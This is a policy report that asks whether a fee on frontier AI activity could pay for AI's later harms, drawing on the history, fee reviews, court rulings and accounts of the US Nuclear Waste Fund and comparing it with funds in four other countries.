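# Could a fee on AI computing cover frontier AI's deferred liabilities? Lessons from the US Nuclear Waste Fund

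## The 1982 bargain on nuclear waste and the question it raises for AI

The Nuclear Waste Fund is a US Treasury account that holds money for the permanent disposal of used fuel from nuclear power plants. Congress created it through the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which took effect in January 1983. Plant owners paid a small fee on every kilowatt-hour they sold, and in return the federal government agreed to begin disposing of their used fuel by 31 January 1998, but it has not begun. Owners stopped paying in 2014, after a court ruling. The fund held $51 billion in September 2025, according to the text for a House hearing in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). Taxpayers cover the damages for the missed deadline through a separate Treasury account, not the fund.

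The arrangement was meant to cover a deferred liability, a cost that an activity causes now but someone must pay later. Some lawyers, economists and politicians expect artificial intelligence to leave such costs. If they are right, a fee on AI activity, saved in a reserved fund, might make the industry pay for them while it still has customers and income. The nuclear fund provides more than forty years of evidence on how such a scheme can go.

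### Why the cost outlives the plant

Nuclear fuel is mostly uranium. After several years in a reactor it can no longer sustain a chain reaction economically, and it comes out hot and highly radioactive. Operators first put it in deep pools of water, which cool it and block the radiation, and after some years they can move it into dry casks elsewhere on the site. The U.S. Code defines spent nuclear fuel as fuel that has been withdrawn from a reactor after irradiation and has not been reprocessed, meaning that its elements have not been chemically separated to recover plutonium and uranium for new fuel. The utilities that built the existing US reactors expected to send their spent fuel away for reprocessing or burial. But reprocessing never became a commercial business in the United States, and the government has not opened a burial site, so nearly all of the fuel is still at the plants that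 produced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) puts the total at about 99,000 metric tons in May 2026, growing by some 2,200 tons a year.

According to the same survey, spent fuel needs to be isolated from the environment for up to a million years. A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and each extension adds 20. The plant earns money only while it runs, but the casks need guarding and monitoring long after that. About a quarter of the 75 storage sites no longer have a working reactor. Reactors can also close early, which leaves their owners less time to save. Thirteen US reactors closed for good between 2013 and April 2022, all with substantial time left on their licences or on extensions their owners had obtained or planned to seek. Seven of them closed because they could not compete in their electricity markets. The reason to collect a little on each unit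 of electricity as the plant sells it is that an owner who waited until closure to start saving for disposal would have no sales left to charge the cost to, and the customers who had used the power would have stopped paying for it.

### What each side promised

The disposal part of the 1982 Act opens with Congress's finding that thirty years of federal effort to solve the waste problem had been inadequate. Congress found that the federal government was responsible for permanent disposal, but that those who generated or owned the waste should pay for it. They also had to store the fuel at their own expense until the government accepted it.

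The Act authorised the Secretary of Energy to sign contracts with anyone who generated or owned spent nuclear fuel, and the Department of Energy did so on uniform terms, known as the Standard Contract. Owners agreed to pay fees sufficient to offset the programme's spending, starting at one mill (a tenth of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. In return, the Secretary agreed to begin disposing of the fuel by 31 January 1998. Owners of fuel burned before the fee began owed a one-time charge instead, and under the U.S. Code anyone who pays that charge has no further financial obligation to the federal government for the long-term storage and disposal of that fuel. Utilities were therefore paying to be relieved of an open-ended liability, at a price Congress set before anyone had chosen a site.

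This was formally a bargain, but utilities had little choice about entering it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not issue or renew a reactor licence unless the applicant has signed a contract with the Secretary or is negotiating one in good faith. Utilities passed the cost on to households and businesses through their electricity bills, on the principle that people who benefited from nuclear power should pay for its waste. The money went into the Nuclear Waste Fund, and the Secretary may spend it only on the waste programme and only if Congress permits the spending through an appropriation.

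To keep its side of the bargain, the government needed somewhere to put the fuel, and the 1982 Act set out a process for choosing two deep underground repositories for permanent disposal. In 1987 Congress dropped the second and named Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only candidate. Nevada vetoed the site in 2002, Congress overrode the veto, and in 2008 the Department of Energy applied for a licence to build there. Two years later the Obama administration abandoned the project, citing the state's opposition, and Congress has appropriated no new money for it since the 2010 fiscal year. A federal court ordered the Commission to resume its review in 2013. The Commission's staff found that the repository would meet the applicable standards but advised against authorising construction until questions of land and water rights were settled. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law authorises,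 and nobody is building there. In January 2026 the Department began again by inviting states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine fuel manufacture and reprocessing with final disposal. It received 28 applications from 26 states (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026) and in July signed non-binding memoranda with five of them (*U.S. Department of Energy shortlists five states for nuclear sites*). West Virginia signed one in September. On 1 December the Department chose Tennessee, Oklahoma and Utah to draft host agreements. *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (Eggers, 2026) reported that this eliminated Louisiana and Idaho, but *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus* (Mullenix, 2026) reported that Idaho was still negotiating. Commissioners in three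 of the five Tennessee counties under study, Rhea, Clay and Morgan, voted against the campus this autumn.

### Frontier AI and costs that arrive late

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most capable general AI models. In training, its computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it can do. A large model has trillions of parameters. Training compute is the amount of computing this takes, measured in arithmetic operations. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Developers meter and sell inference by the token, a small unit of text or data, often a word or part of one. Operations, tokens and company revenue are all candidates for a fee base, the quantity on which a fee is charged, as the kilowatt-hour was for nuclear plants.

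Spent fuel can be weighed, but the costs people expect from AI are more varied, and there are several arguments that outsiders will bear them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes the legal argument that AI supply chains routinely produce harms that cross borders and jurisdictions. Developers deploy their systems worldwide over shared data infrastructure, while countries differ greatly in their capacity to oversee them. The paper predicts that these harms will become more frequent and more severe, and that liability law tied to one territory will increasingly fail to reach them. For remedies, it looks to compensation schemes in other fields, including vaccine injury and commercial nuclear power. Its forecast draws on analyses of AI risk and gives no figure that could be used to set a fee. Nuclear liability law also differs from the Nuclear Waste Fund, because it covers accidents, which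 may never happen, while the fund covers waste that every reactor produces.

Another version rests on companies' ability to pay. A harm may come to light years after a model's release, when the developer may be out of business, or the loss may exceed everything the developer owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court orders, which leaves victims or taxpayers to absorb the loss. The company also has less reason to spend money on preventing the harm, since it would not pay for all the damage. The problem is worse for a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because it cannot recall the copies, and people may keep using them, including in harmful ways, long after the model stops earning it money. This is perhaps AI's closest parallel to a closed nuclear plant that still stores its spent fuel on site.

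If businesses replace staff with AI, the people who lose their jobs also bear a cost that does not appear on any AI company's books. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has suggested that AI firms contribute to a federal fund to reinvest in workers, though without giving an amount, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. OpenAI has suggested that governments could raise taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or explore taxes related to automated labour, to pay for social programmes.

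### The argument for copying the fund

A search found no published proposal to copy the Nuclear Waste Fund for AI. The nearest ideas are compulsory liability insurance for developers and various levies. Some would apply to tokens or to the processing power that trains and runs AI (the "compute tax" that PYMNTS describes). Bloomberg Law's *Alaska is a model for taxing AI as an extracted natural resource* describes a levy on each model parameter, with the proceeds going to a national investment fund. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* covers Senator Bernie Sanders's draft bill for a levy on company shares. The closest in form is the royalty in Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend*, a few dollars per megawatt-hour collected at the electricity meters of large AI data centres. None of these levies commits the government to dealing with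 a particular later cost in return for the money, as the 1982 bargain did.

The case for copying the whole exchange therefore has to be put together from its parts. It needs five premises:

1. Frontier AI creates a deferred cost that people can foresee now.
2. Some unit of AI activity, such as an operation, a token or a dollar of revenue, tracks that cost.
3. A fee on the unit can raise enough money before the cost falls due.
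4. The money stays reserved for that cost.
5. The government does what it promised in return, or pays if it does not.

If all five hold, Congress could charge frontier developers as they work, and the people who profit from AI would pay for its later harms instead of the victims or the general taxpayer. The scheme needs all five. Without a foreseeable cost to save for, the fee is a tax, though perhaps a good one. Developers also pay for nothing if the government does not deliver the service it promised.

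Foreseeing a cost requires some idea of its size and timing as well as its likelihood. By 1982 the spent fuel already existed, engineers could count it and project how much more would come, and the main unknown was the price of burying it. Much of what people fear from AI is instead a contingent liability, a cost that falls due only if some uncertain event happens. Someone who thinks a serious AI accident is probable this decade may still have no idea how much to collect, or by when.

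Nuclear power's unit of output was unusually closely tied to its waste cost, because the reaction that makes the heat also makes the waste. Before 2014 the fee raised about $750 million a year, which at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour implies about 750 billion kilowatt-hours. Reactors produced about 2,200 tons of new spent fuel a year, or roughly three milligrams per kilowatt-hour. Congress relied on the same link for older fuel when it ordered a charge per kilogram equivalent to a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Tokens have no such physical tie to harm. A user translating a novel may consume far more of them than a user looking for a way to break into a bank. A supporter of the fee can fairly answer that a fund needs money more than precision, if the only aim is to have cash ready. But the supporter must then give up the claim that each developer pays for the risk it creates, since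 a careful company and a careless one with the same output would owe the same amount.

The timing of losses matters as much as the fee rate. Utilities had fifteen years between the first fees and the 1998 deadline, and the cost of a repository is spread over decades, but an AI loss could arrive in a fund's second year. If the nuclear fund falls short, the 1982 Act lets the Secretary of Energy borrow from the Treasury, within limits that Congress sets in appropriation acts, and repay the loan from the fund. A similar rule for AI would let later developers pay for earlier losses, if enough of them were still in business.

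By law, the Nuclear Waste Fund can be spent only on the waste programme, but the programme can't use the money without a fresh decision by Congress. Sweden also finances its nuclear waste fund with a charge per kilowatt-hour, which it adjusts regularly as cost estimates change, and the fund now holds about 83 billion kronor, according to *What Fälldin Knew*, an essay by saraeson, a former employee of SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company. A poor result in one country may therefore owe more to its institutions than to the fee.

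The Department of Energy promised to take ownership of nuclear waste and bury it. It is hard to name an equivalent service for AI, since a government cannot dispose of a fraud, a cyberattack or a lost career. It could promise to pay compensation, but it would then be acting more like an insurer than a disposal contractor. The utilities also had signed contracts and could sue when the government failed to perform. Members of the public harmed by an AI system would have no such contract, so they would need Congress to give them a comparable right.

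The following sections test each premise, first on the nuclear record and then on AI. They start with the fee, which Congress set at one mill and a court stopped three decades later.

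## How the one-mill fee was set, reviewed and stopped

Congress fixed the fee in the 1982 Act at one mill per kilowatt-hour and told the Secretary of Energy to check every year whether that was the right amount. The idea of charging utilities as they produced the waste came partly from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. OTA's *Managing Commercial High-Level Radioactive Waste* (1982) recommended a mandatory fee and projected that deep repositories would account for only a small percentage of the total cost of nuclear power if the government could find suitable sites.

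Soon after the Act took effect, the Department of Energy's first cost study, *Report on financing the disposal of commercial spent nuclear fuel* (1983), estimated that the programme would cost $18 billion to $20 billion in 1982 dollars and that a one-mill fee would cover it. The study assumed 3 percent inflation and 165 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and capacity in 2000 was a little under 100 gigawatts. Fewer reactors meant less waste to bury, but also fewer kilowatt-hours over which to spread the costs that do not depend on the amount of waste, such as choosing and studying a site. Officials expected to adjust the fee as prices and plans changed, but no Secretary proposed a change until a court ordered one to do so in 2013.

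### From the reactor to the electricity bill

Owners owed the fee on electricity from 7 April 1983. The Department's *Standard Contract for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel and/or High-Level Radioactive Waste* (1983), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each owner to report its output and pay every quarter. The fee applies to electricity "generated and sold", which is the output of the plant's generator minus the power the plant itself uses, with an allowance for electricity that the owners lose in transmission, use in their own business or give away. The Department at first charged for everything a reactor generated, until a federal appeals court ruled that the Act covered only net output. The Department had estimated the difference at $16 million to $20 million for 1984.

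Congress meant plant owners to pass the cost on to their customers, and the Senate record of December 1982 describes the scheme as recovering the full cost from "nuclear power-supplied ratepayers". Customers would hardly have noticed the fee, since a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of purely nuclear electricity in a year would have covered $10 of it. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, found that the fee equaled 1.34 percent of the average US household electricity price in 1988 (GAO 1990). Where state regulators set prices from a utility's costs, customers paid the fee directly. In a competitive market, a nuclear plant cannot simply add a mill to its price, because competing gas and coal plants do not owe the fee. Some of the cost there probably fell on owners.

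State totals also show only roughly where the customers who bore the fee were. Plants in Illinois had paid about $2.3 billion by the end of 2025, more than those in any other state, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*. But some of their electricity went to customers outside Illinois.

### How closely kilowatt-hours follow waste

Each year, plants paid about $750 million in fees and discharged about 2,000 metric tons of spent fuel, according to Congressional Budget Office testimony (Cawley 2009, *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*). That is about $375,000 a ton, or about $340,000 a ton using the more recent estimate of 2,200 tons a year.

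A formula in the Standard Contract provides a check on this. It uses the fuel's burnup, which is the heat produced in megawatt-days per metric ton of uranium. For fuel that was inside a reactor when the fee began, the contract multiplies burnup by 0.0078 to get a charge in dollars per kilogram. Each megawatt-day per ton equals 24 kilowatt-hours of heat per kilogram. A nuclear plant turns roughly a third of that heat into electricity, or 7.8 kilowatt-hours, and at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour the fee on that is $0.0078. By this formula, a fee of $340 to $375 per kilogram corresponds to a burnup of about 44,000 to 48,000 megawatt-days per ton, which is normal for modern fuel.

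When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and leaves behind lighter radioactive atoms, called fission products. Each split releases about the same amount of heat, so the quantity of fission products is almost exactly proportional to the heat. But fission products make up only 3.5 percent of spent fuel by OTA's estimate, and about 95 percent is still uranium oxide. The weight to pack, ship and bury for a given amount of energy therefore depends on how long the operator left the fuel in the reactor. A plant that gets twice the energy from each ton pays twice the fee per ton, for fuel that is hotter and more radioactive but no heavier.

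The Department allowed for this when it set the one-time fee for fuel burned before April 1983, which had to average one mill per kilowatt-hour. The contract set the fee at $80 per kilogram for the most lightly used fuel (burnup up to 5,000) and $184 for fuel with a burnup above 20,000, with two steps in between. At exactly one mill per kilowatt-hour, the fee for fuel with a burnup of 5,000 would have been $39 per kilogram. The actual fee was about twice that, presumably because a kilogram needs handling and burial however little electricity it produced.

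Kilowatt-hours track the amount of waste better than they track the cost of the programme. Site investigation, testing and administration were among the largest items in the Department's estimates, and they cost much the same whether the repository takes 60,000 tons or 70,000. A per-unit fee can cover these fixed costs only if someone correctly forecasts the number of units. A fee on AI activity would have the same problem, even if its unit tracked harm as well as the kilowatt-hour tracks fission products.

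### The one-time fee that some owners still owe

Owners could pay for their old fuel without interest by mid-1985 (or within two years of signing, if later), over ten years with interest, or in a single payment at any time before the Department first collected their fuel. The deferred payment accrued interest at the 13-week Treasury bill rate, which is normally lower than the rate at which a company can borrow.

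The Department has never collected any fuel, so the deferred payments have never fallen due. At the end of 2025 owners in eight states still owed about $2.8 billion in principal and interest, about 45 percent of it in Illinois. This debt is modest beside the total the fund is expected to need, but it is also a long-term loan, with no fixed repayment date, to private companies. In 1990 GAO criticised the Department for leaving the uncertainty of these payments out of its reviews.

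### The yearly test

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to evaluate annually whether the fee will bring in enough to offset the programme's costs. If the Secretary determines that it is bringing in too much or too little, he or she must propose an adjustment "to insure full cost recovery", which takes effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days. The original Act allowed either house to block a change on its own, but the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in 1983, in an immigration case. In *Alabama Power Company v. United States Department of Energy* (Tjoflat, 2002), a federal appeals court held that the Secretary's power to adjust the fee survived that ruling, so a proposed change takes effect after the 90 days unless Congress passes a statute to stop it.

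To test the fee, the Department forecast the fund's balance year by year to the end of the programme:

next year's balance = this year's balance × (1 + interest rate) + fee × kilowatt-hours sold − spending

In its February 1985 review, the Department of Energy judged the fee adequate if the final balance was positive. This test is looser than full cost recovery, which would require a final balance of about zero. The 2008 review covered the period to 2129, with the last waste going underground in 2069, followed by sixty years of monitoring and closure.

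Over such a period, the result depends heavily on interest. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $19 at 3 percent a year and about $50 at 4 percent. In its reviews from 1984 to 1987, the Department consistently forecast total fee income of about $30 billion to $35 billion, but its forecasts of interest under its high-cost plans ranged from about $11 billion to $102 billion.

Inflation also matters because it raises the programme's costs while the fee stays fixed at one mill. The Department's cost-estimating staff estimated the effect in February 1989. The table gives their results, as GAO reported them, assuming one repository, no new reactors and an interest rate always three percentage points above inflation.

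| Yearly inflation | Fee needed to cover costs (mills) | Final balance with a one-mill fee (billions of 1988 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6 |
| 2% | 1.08 | −14 |
| 3% | 1.18 | −30 |
| 4% | 1.29 | −44 |

The fee was adequate only if inflation stayed below 2 percent for a century, which the staff thought unlikely. Inflation had averaged 5.3 percent over the previous 25 years.

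### Why the rate stayed at one mill

By 2002 owners had been paying the same rate for 19 years. Tjoflat quoted a 1988 remark by the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, that the Secretary, like Goldilocks, always found the fee "not too high, and not too low, but just right".

The fee stayed at one mill partly because the Department treated uncertainty as a reason to leave it alone, whether forecasts showed a surplus or a deficit. In 1984 the Secretary thought it prudent to wait until the programme was better defined. In 1986 and 1987 many forecasts showed more income than cost, but the Department decided against a cut because the surpluses were smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The 1987 review also projected deficits of $21 billion to $76 billion if inflation ran at 4 percent, but the Department did not propose an increase. By 1990 it had a formal policy of recommending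 a change only when there was a "compelling case" for one. Such a case was unlikely ever to arise, because the programme would last a century and had no finished design.

The Department also declined to name a most likely forecast. It ran what officials called an "envelope of cases", varying the interest rate and the numbers of reactors and repositories, to see when the fee would need to start rising automatically with inflation. In some cases the increases should have begun in 1988, and in others they would never be needed. GAO urged the Department to choose a realistic inflation rate and defend it. The Department replied that a single case was inappropriate when so much was uncertain. GAO also concluded that automatic increases would need a new law and asked Congress to pass one, but Congress did not. The Department did not review the fee in 1988 or 1989 because it was reorganising the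 programme around Yucca Mountain.

The people involved had little reason to press the issue. Utilities did not want a higher fee, and the government did not want a lower one because fee income reduces the reported federal deficit, as Judge Laurence Silberman pointed out in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2012).

Meanwhile, inflation cut the fee's value by more than half. The US Consumer Price Index averaged 99.6 in 1983, when the fee began, and 236.7 in 2014, so one mill in 2014 was worth about 0.42 mills in 1983 money. To keep its original value, the fee would have had to rise to about 2.4 mills, which would have raised roughly $1.8 billion a year on the same sales instead of $750 million.

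This did not empty the fund, because the Department was spending the money much more slowly than it had planned. By September 2008 interest had added $12.8 billion to the $16.3 billion that owners had paid in. The 2008 review found that most scenarios ended in surplus, even though the estimated cost of the programme had reached about $96 billion in 2007 dollars, roughly a fifth of it for waste from the government's weapons programmes. The fee had not kept up with inflation, but each year of delay gave the fund longer to earn interest, so the fee was adequate partly because the government had not provided the service.

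### The rulings of 2012 and 2013

This practice ended when the government abandoned Yucca Mountain. The Department issued no review in 2009 but kept collecting the fee. Plant owners sued, as did the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents the state officials who oversee electricity prices. The Secretary then produced a short review in November 2010, with no forecast of costs or income. The Department explained in an official memorandum that it knew of no evidence that the fee was too high or too low, and that in any case it could use Yucca Mountain's costs to estimate those of whatever replaced it.

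In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. Silberman wrote for the court that the Act required the Secretary to evaluate the fee, so he could not wait for someone to bring him evidence. He also could not rely on the costs of a site that the Department itself had called unworkable without explaining why that site was typical of others. Using those costs also ignored timing, because the 2008 figures assumed that construction would start in 2011. If heavy spending was now decades away, the fund would earn interest for much longer.

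The court also found that the government had compared the fund with the wrong total. The $97 billion figure included money already spent and the cost of disposing of defence waste. The civilian share of future costs was about $66 billion. The court estimated that the fund could grow to that sum in less than twenty years without further fees, and its $51 billion balance in September 2025 is roughly on that path. The judges could have suspended the fee at once, but they gave the Secretary six months to do a proper review.

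The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Fee Adequacy Assessment Report* (2013) was far more elaborate. It combined three estimates of the disposal cost, two assumptions about defence waste's share of that cost and seven economic forecasts into 42 scenarios. About 38 percent of them ended in deficit, and the final balance ranged from a deficit of $2 trillion to a surplus of $4.9 trillion. The Secretary, Steven Chu, concluded from this that owners were paying neither too much nor too little.

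Silberman (2013), writing for the court in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, called the range "absolutely useless as an analytical technique" for deciding whether the fee was adequate. The judges thought the Secretary had again declined to decide. The disposal plan behind the numbers also conflicted with the Act. It ruled out Yucca Mountain, the only site the law allowed the Department to consider, and assumed that a temporary store could open before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a repository. It also required the host state's consent, although the Act lets Congress override a state's objection, and scheduled a repository to open in 2048.

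The government complained that the court had put it in an impossible position, unable to use either Yucca Mountain's costs or those of an alternative. Silberman answered that the government had created the problem itself, since it could have used Yucca Mountain's figures if it were still pursuing the site. In November 2013 the court ordered the Secretary to propose a fee of zero, to last until he complied with the existing Act or Congress enacted another plan.

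This reasoning is a sound reading of the statute, but it may overstate how much a plan would have helped. The Department attributed the enormous spread in its results mainly to the long-term economic outlook and secondarily to the cost of disposal. A licensed repository at Yucca Mountain would have reduced uncertainty about disposal costs, but not about interest rates in 2100. A plan does provide dates and costs that can be used to defend a best estimate, which GAO had asked for in 1988.

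The rulings also show that the wording of a fee matters. The owners won because Congress had promised full cost recovery and required a yearly test of it. Tjoflat had considered striking out the adjustment clause, which would have kept the fee at one mill until Congress changed it and left the owners with no faulty review to challenge. Congress could protect an AI fee from this kind of lawsuit by fixing the rate and omitting the test, but developers would then have no legal way to object if they paid for years towards a service that nobody was planning.

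### Fuel burned without a fee

In January 2014 the Secretary sent Congress a proposal for a zero fee while asking the full court to rehear the case. In his letter, included in the Department of Energy's *Petition and Letters from Secretary of Energy regarding US DOE Proposal* (2014), he wrote that he was making the proposal "notwithstanding the absence of the determination" that the Act required. The request for a rehearing failed, and collection stopped in May 2014. The state regulators' association had already welcomed the November ruling. In World Nuclear News' *Court orders halt to nuclear waste fees*, its executive director, Charles Gray, said customers had kept their side of the deal and had only "a hole in the Nevada desert" to show for it.

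Critics of the ruling point out that reactors kept producing waste after the payments stopped. *Nuclear Waste Fund*, an article by Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, argues that taxpayers are still responsible for disposal, so pausing collection only leaves less money for it. On this view, one mill was too low even before 2014, because it included no payment to taxpayers for the risk that a first-of-its-kind project would run over budget. The article accepts that utilities had reason to distrust the government with more money. It favoured holding the fees in escrow until a real programme existed, which would have protected the utilities while still requiring them to pay. But the Act requires all fee income to go into the Nuclear Waste Fund immediately, so an escrow account would probably have needed new legislation.

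The court had already addressed part of this objection. The government argued that stopping the fee would shift costs to future customers, and Silberman replied that any change to the fee does that. He added that the ruling did not relieve owners of their obligation "to ultimately pay for the cost of their waste disposal", and that payments would resume if a valid review found that the fund needed them.

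That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the Department can charge only for electricity that a plant has yet to sell. It cannot bill owners for fuel burned since May 2014. It could raise the rate later, but then the plants still running would pay for the ones that had closed. GAO warned in 1990 that the remaining reactors, taxpayers or both would have to cover any shortfall. Owners that closed reactors after the fee stopped have paid nothing for the fuel those reactors burned in their last years. If $750 million a year is still a fair estimate of fee income, the fund has missed more than $9 billion since 2014. Over the same period reactors have discharged some 25,000 tons of spent fuel, about a quarter of the national total.

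Whether that money will be needed depends on the cost of a repository that nobody has designed. If interest alone covers that cost, the owners were right that they had paid enough. Longer reactor licences also give the Department more time to collect the fee than it expected in 1990, when it thought the last plants would close in 2037. But the Department's new search for host states would not by itself restart the fee, because Congress has not passed a plan for a repository anywhere but Yucca Mountain.

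## Who holds the money and who may spend it

Fee payments went to the US Treasury, which credited them to the Nuclear Waste Fund and used the cash for the government's ordinary spending. In exchange, the fund received Treasury securities, which are promises to repay with interest, so one part of the government has in effect lent money to another. The 1982 Act allows the Secretary of the Treasury to invest the fund's unspent balance in such securities. They are nonmarketable, as Cawley told Congress in 2009, so the fund cannot sell them to outside investors.

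The interest is also a transfer within the government. It raises the amount that the waste programme may one day use, but it brings in no money from outside. When the fund cashes in a security to pay a contractor, the Treasury must tax, borrow from the public or spend less on something else. The Treasury owes the fund this debt as firmly as it owes other bondholders, although critics sometimes conclude that the money is gone because the Treasury, like any borrower, spent the cash. The important difference is that a pension fund with $51 billion of ordinary Treasury bonds could sell some on any working day, whereas the Secretary of Energy needs an appropriation to use the fund's money.

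### Why a full fund can stand idle

Under federal budget rules, the government recorded the fees as offsetting receipts, a credit against spending, so they reduced the reported deficit. Withdrawals from the fund count as new spending in the year Congress approves them, with no offset from the fees owners paid decades earlier.

The programme therefore has to compete with others for money that its own customers have already paid. Congress divides most of its yearly spending among twelve bills, each with a ceiling, and nuclear waste falls under the one for energy and water. The House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* summary gives a ceiling of $58.0 billion, of which $34.2 billion is for defence. That leaves $23.8 billion for everything else, including scientific research, dams and harbours. Whatever the fund's balance, to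 release one year's interest, about $1.9 billion, the committee would have to take 8 percent of that $23.8 billion from other programmes or persuade Congress to raise the ceiling.

According to *The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S.* (Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2026), Congress intended in 1982 to create a trust fund that users would finance, but White House budget policy and a 1985 deficit-control law turned the fees into something like tax revenue. Barrett, Macfarlane and their nine colleagues are nuclear waste specialists from industry, government, universities and affected communities.

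Congress appropriated $12.04 million from the fund for the Department of Energy's work in fiscal 2025 and again in fiscal 2026. The Department has requested the same amount for fiscal 2027 (*Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). The money pays for guarding the Yucca Mountain site, managing the fund's investments, administering the Standard Contract and legal work. The White House budget office usually releases appropriated money in instalments, but the 1982 Act exempts the fund from this step (OpenOMB's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* cites the clause), so the Department can use the money once Congress has appropriated it. Congress therefore has the main control over spending, although a president can also leave the money idle by not requesting it.

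To dispose of all the existing spent fuel, Congress would have to change the law as well as appropriate more money. The law limits Yucca Mountain, still the only permitted site, to 70,000 tons, which is less than the amount that already exists, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026).

### The accounts to September 2025

The table shows the main lines, in millions of dollars, of the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025.

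| | 1983 to 2025 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Billed to commercial plant owners | 24,593 | 121 |
| Still owed by them | −2,803 | −112 |
| **Received from commercial owners** | 21,790 | 8 |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | 37,349 | 1,947 |
| Received for defence waste | 3,768 | 0 |
| Other appropriations from general taxes | 36 | 8 |
| **Total income** | 62,942 | 1,963 |
| First repository, mainly Yucca Mountain | 7,530 | 2 |
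| Second repository | 109 | 0 |
| Other programme costs | 3,874 | 20 |
| **Total spending** | 11,513 | 22 |
| **Balance, with unspent appropriations** | 51,435 | 1,932 |

Some owners still owe a one-time charge, which keeps accruing interest. As a result, owners received bills for $121 million in a year when the fee was zero. They paid $8 million, so the debt rose.

Interest and investment gains account for 59 percent of the fund's total receipts. They also make up most of what is left, because the programme has withdrawn little. Its $11.5 billion of total spending includes the defence money, which Congress appropriated from general taxes to cover the weapons programme's share of the work. Excluding that and other tax-funded appropriations, the programme has withdrawn about $7.7 billion from the fund. Cawley put withdrawals at $7.1 billion by September 2008, so only about $0.6 billion was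 withdrawn in the next seventeen years. Excluding interest, owners have paid in about $14 billion more than the programme has withdrawn.

In fiscal 2025 the fund earned about 3.9 percent on its opening balance. The programme spent $22 million in total that year, about four days of those earnings. That included $4.1 million for the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent panel that checks the Department's scientific work, and $7.9 million for work on temporary storage. Congress paid for the storage work from general taxes, presumably because the 1982 Act restricts what the fund can be spent on.

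Published balances differ depending on what they include. The Department of Energy's summary for the previous year gives $49.5 billion for September 2024. Another published figure, $52.2 billion, probably includes the $2.7 billion that owners then owed, since the two amounts add up to it. For September 2025 the President's budget (White House (2026)) gives $51.0 billion. The Department gives $51.4 billion, which also includes small sums that Congress had appropriated but the programme had not spent. The budget also lists securities with a face value of $79.1 billion, which is the amount the Treasury will repay when they mature, not the amount available today. The gap between face value and balance suggests that the fund bought many of them at a deep discount.

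The accounting firm KPMG gave the fund's 2025 financial statements a clean opinion but found weak controls over who could use the fund's computer systems, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund’s Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement* (2025). That audit came out in mid-November 2025, but a search in early December 2026 found no accounts for fiscal 2026. The latest figure for September 2026 is therefore the White House's estimate of $53.4 billion. The estimate assumes $379 million in payments to the fund apart from interest, up from $8 million the year before, and the budget gives no reason for the increase.

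### How four other countries hold the money

Sweden, Finland, Germany and Britain have also set money aside for nuclear waste or for dismantling nuclear plants, but none of them requires withdrawals to compete with other spending each year under a spending cap.

| | Legal form | Who invests, and in what | Who sets the payments | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Treasury account | Federal government, in Treasury securities only | Congress, with yearly review by the Secretary of Energy | No repository; no site under construction |
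| Sweden | Government authority | Its board, under investment rules | Government, on a proposal from the National Debt Office | Repository under construction |
| Finland | State fund outside the budget | The fund | Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment | Repository licensed to operate, October 2026 |
| Germany | Public-law foundation | The foundation, in shares, bonds and other assets worldwide | Parliament, once, in 2017 | No site chosen |
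| Britain | Company owned by a trust | The company, though most of the money sits with the government | Agreements between the government and the plants' owner | £2.4 billion paid out for decommissioning |

Sweden's system resembles the American one most closely, since reactor owners pay by the kilowatt-hour into a public fund. The Swedish Nuclear Waste Fund has no staff, and another government agency administers it. The government appoints the fund's board, including two members whom the fee payers suggest. Every three years SKB, which the reactor owners set up, estimates what the remaining work will cost. Its latest estimate, *Plan 2025* (2025), is the basis for fees from 2027 to 2029. The National Debt Office reviews the estimate and proposes fees, and the government sets them.

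The Swedish fee averaged 0.08 kronor per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to SKB, or about eight times the old US fee at recent exchange rates. The comparison is rough because the Swedish fee also pays for dismantling reactors, which US owners finance separately. The two systems differ more in who owes what than in the rate. Owners of closed Swedish reactors keep paying fixed yearly sums, while the US fee ends when a plant closes. Swedish owners must make up any shortfall and get back any surplus (Nuclear Waste Fund). They also provide guarantees worth 81 billion kronor, almost as much as the fund holds. If a reactor closes early or costs jump, the state can call on these guarantees before it turns to taxpayers.

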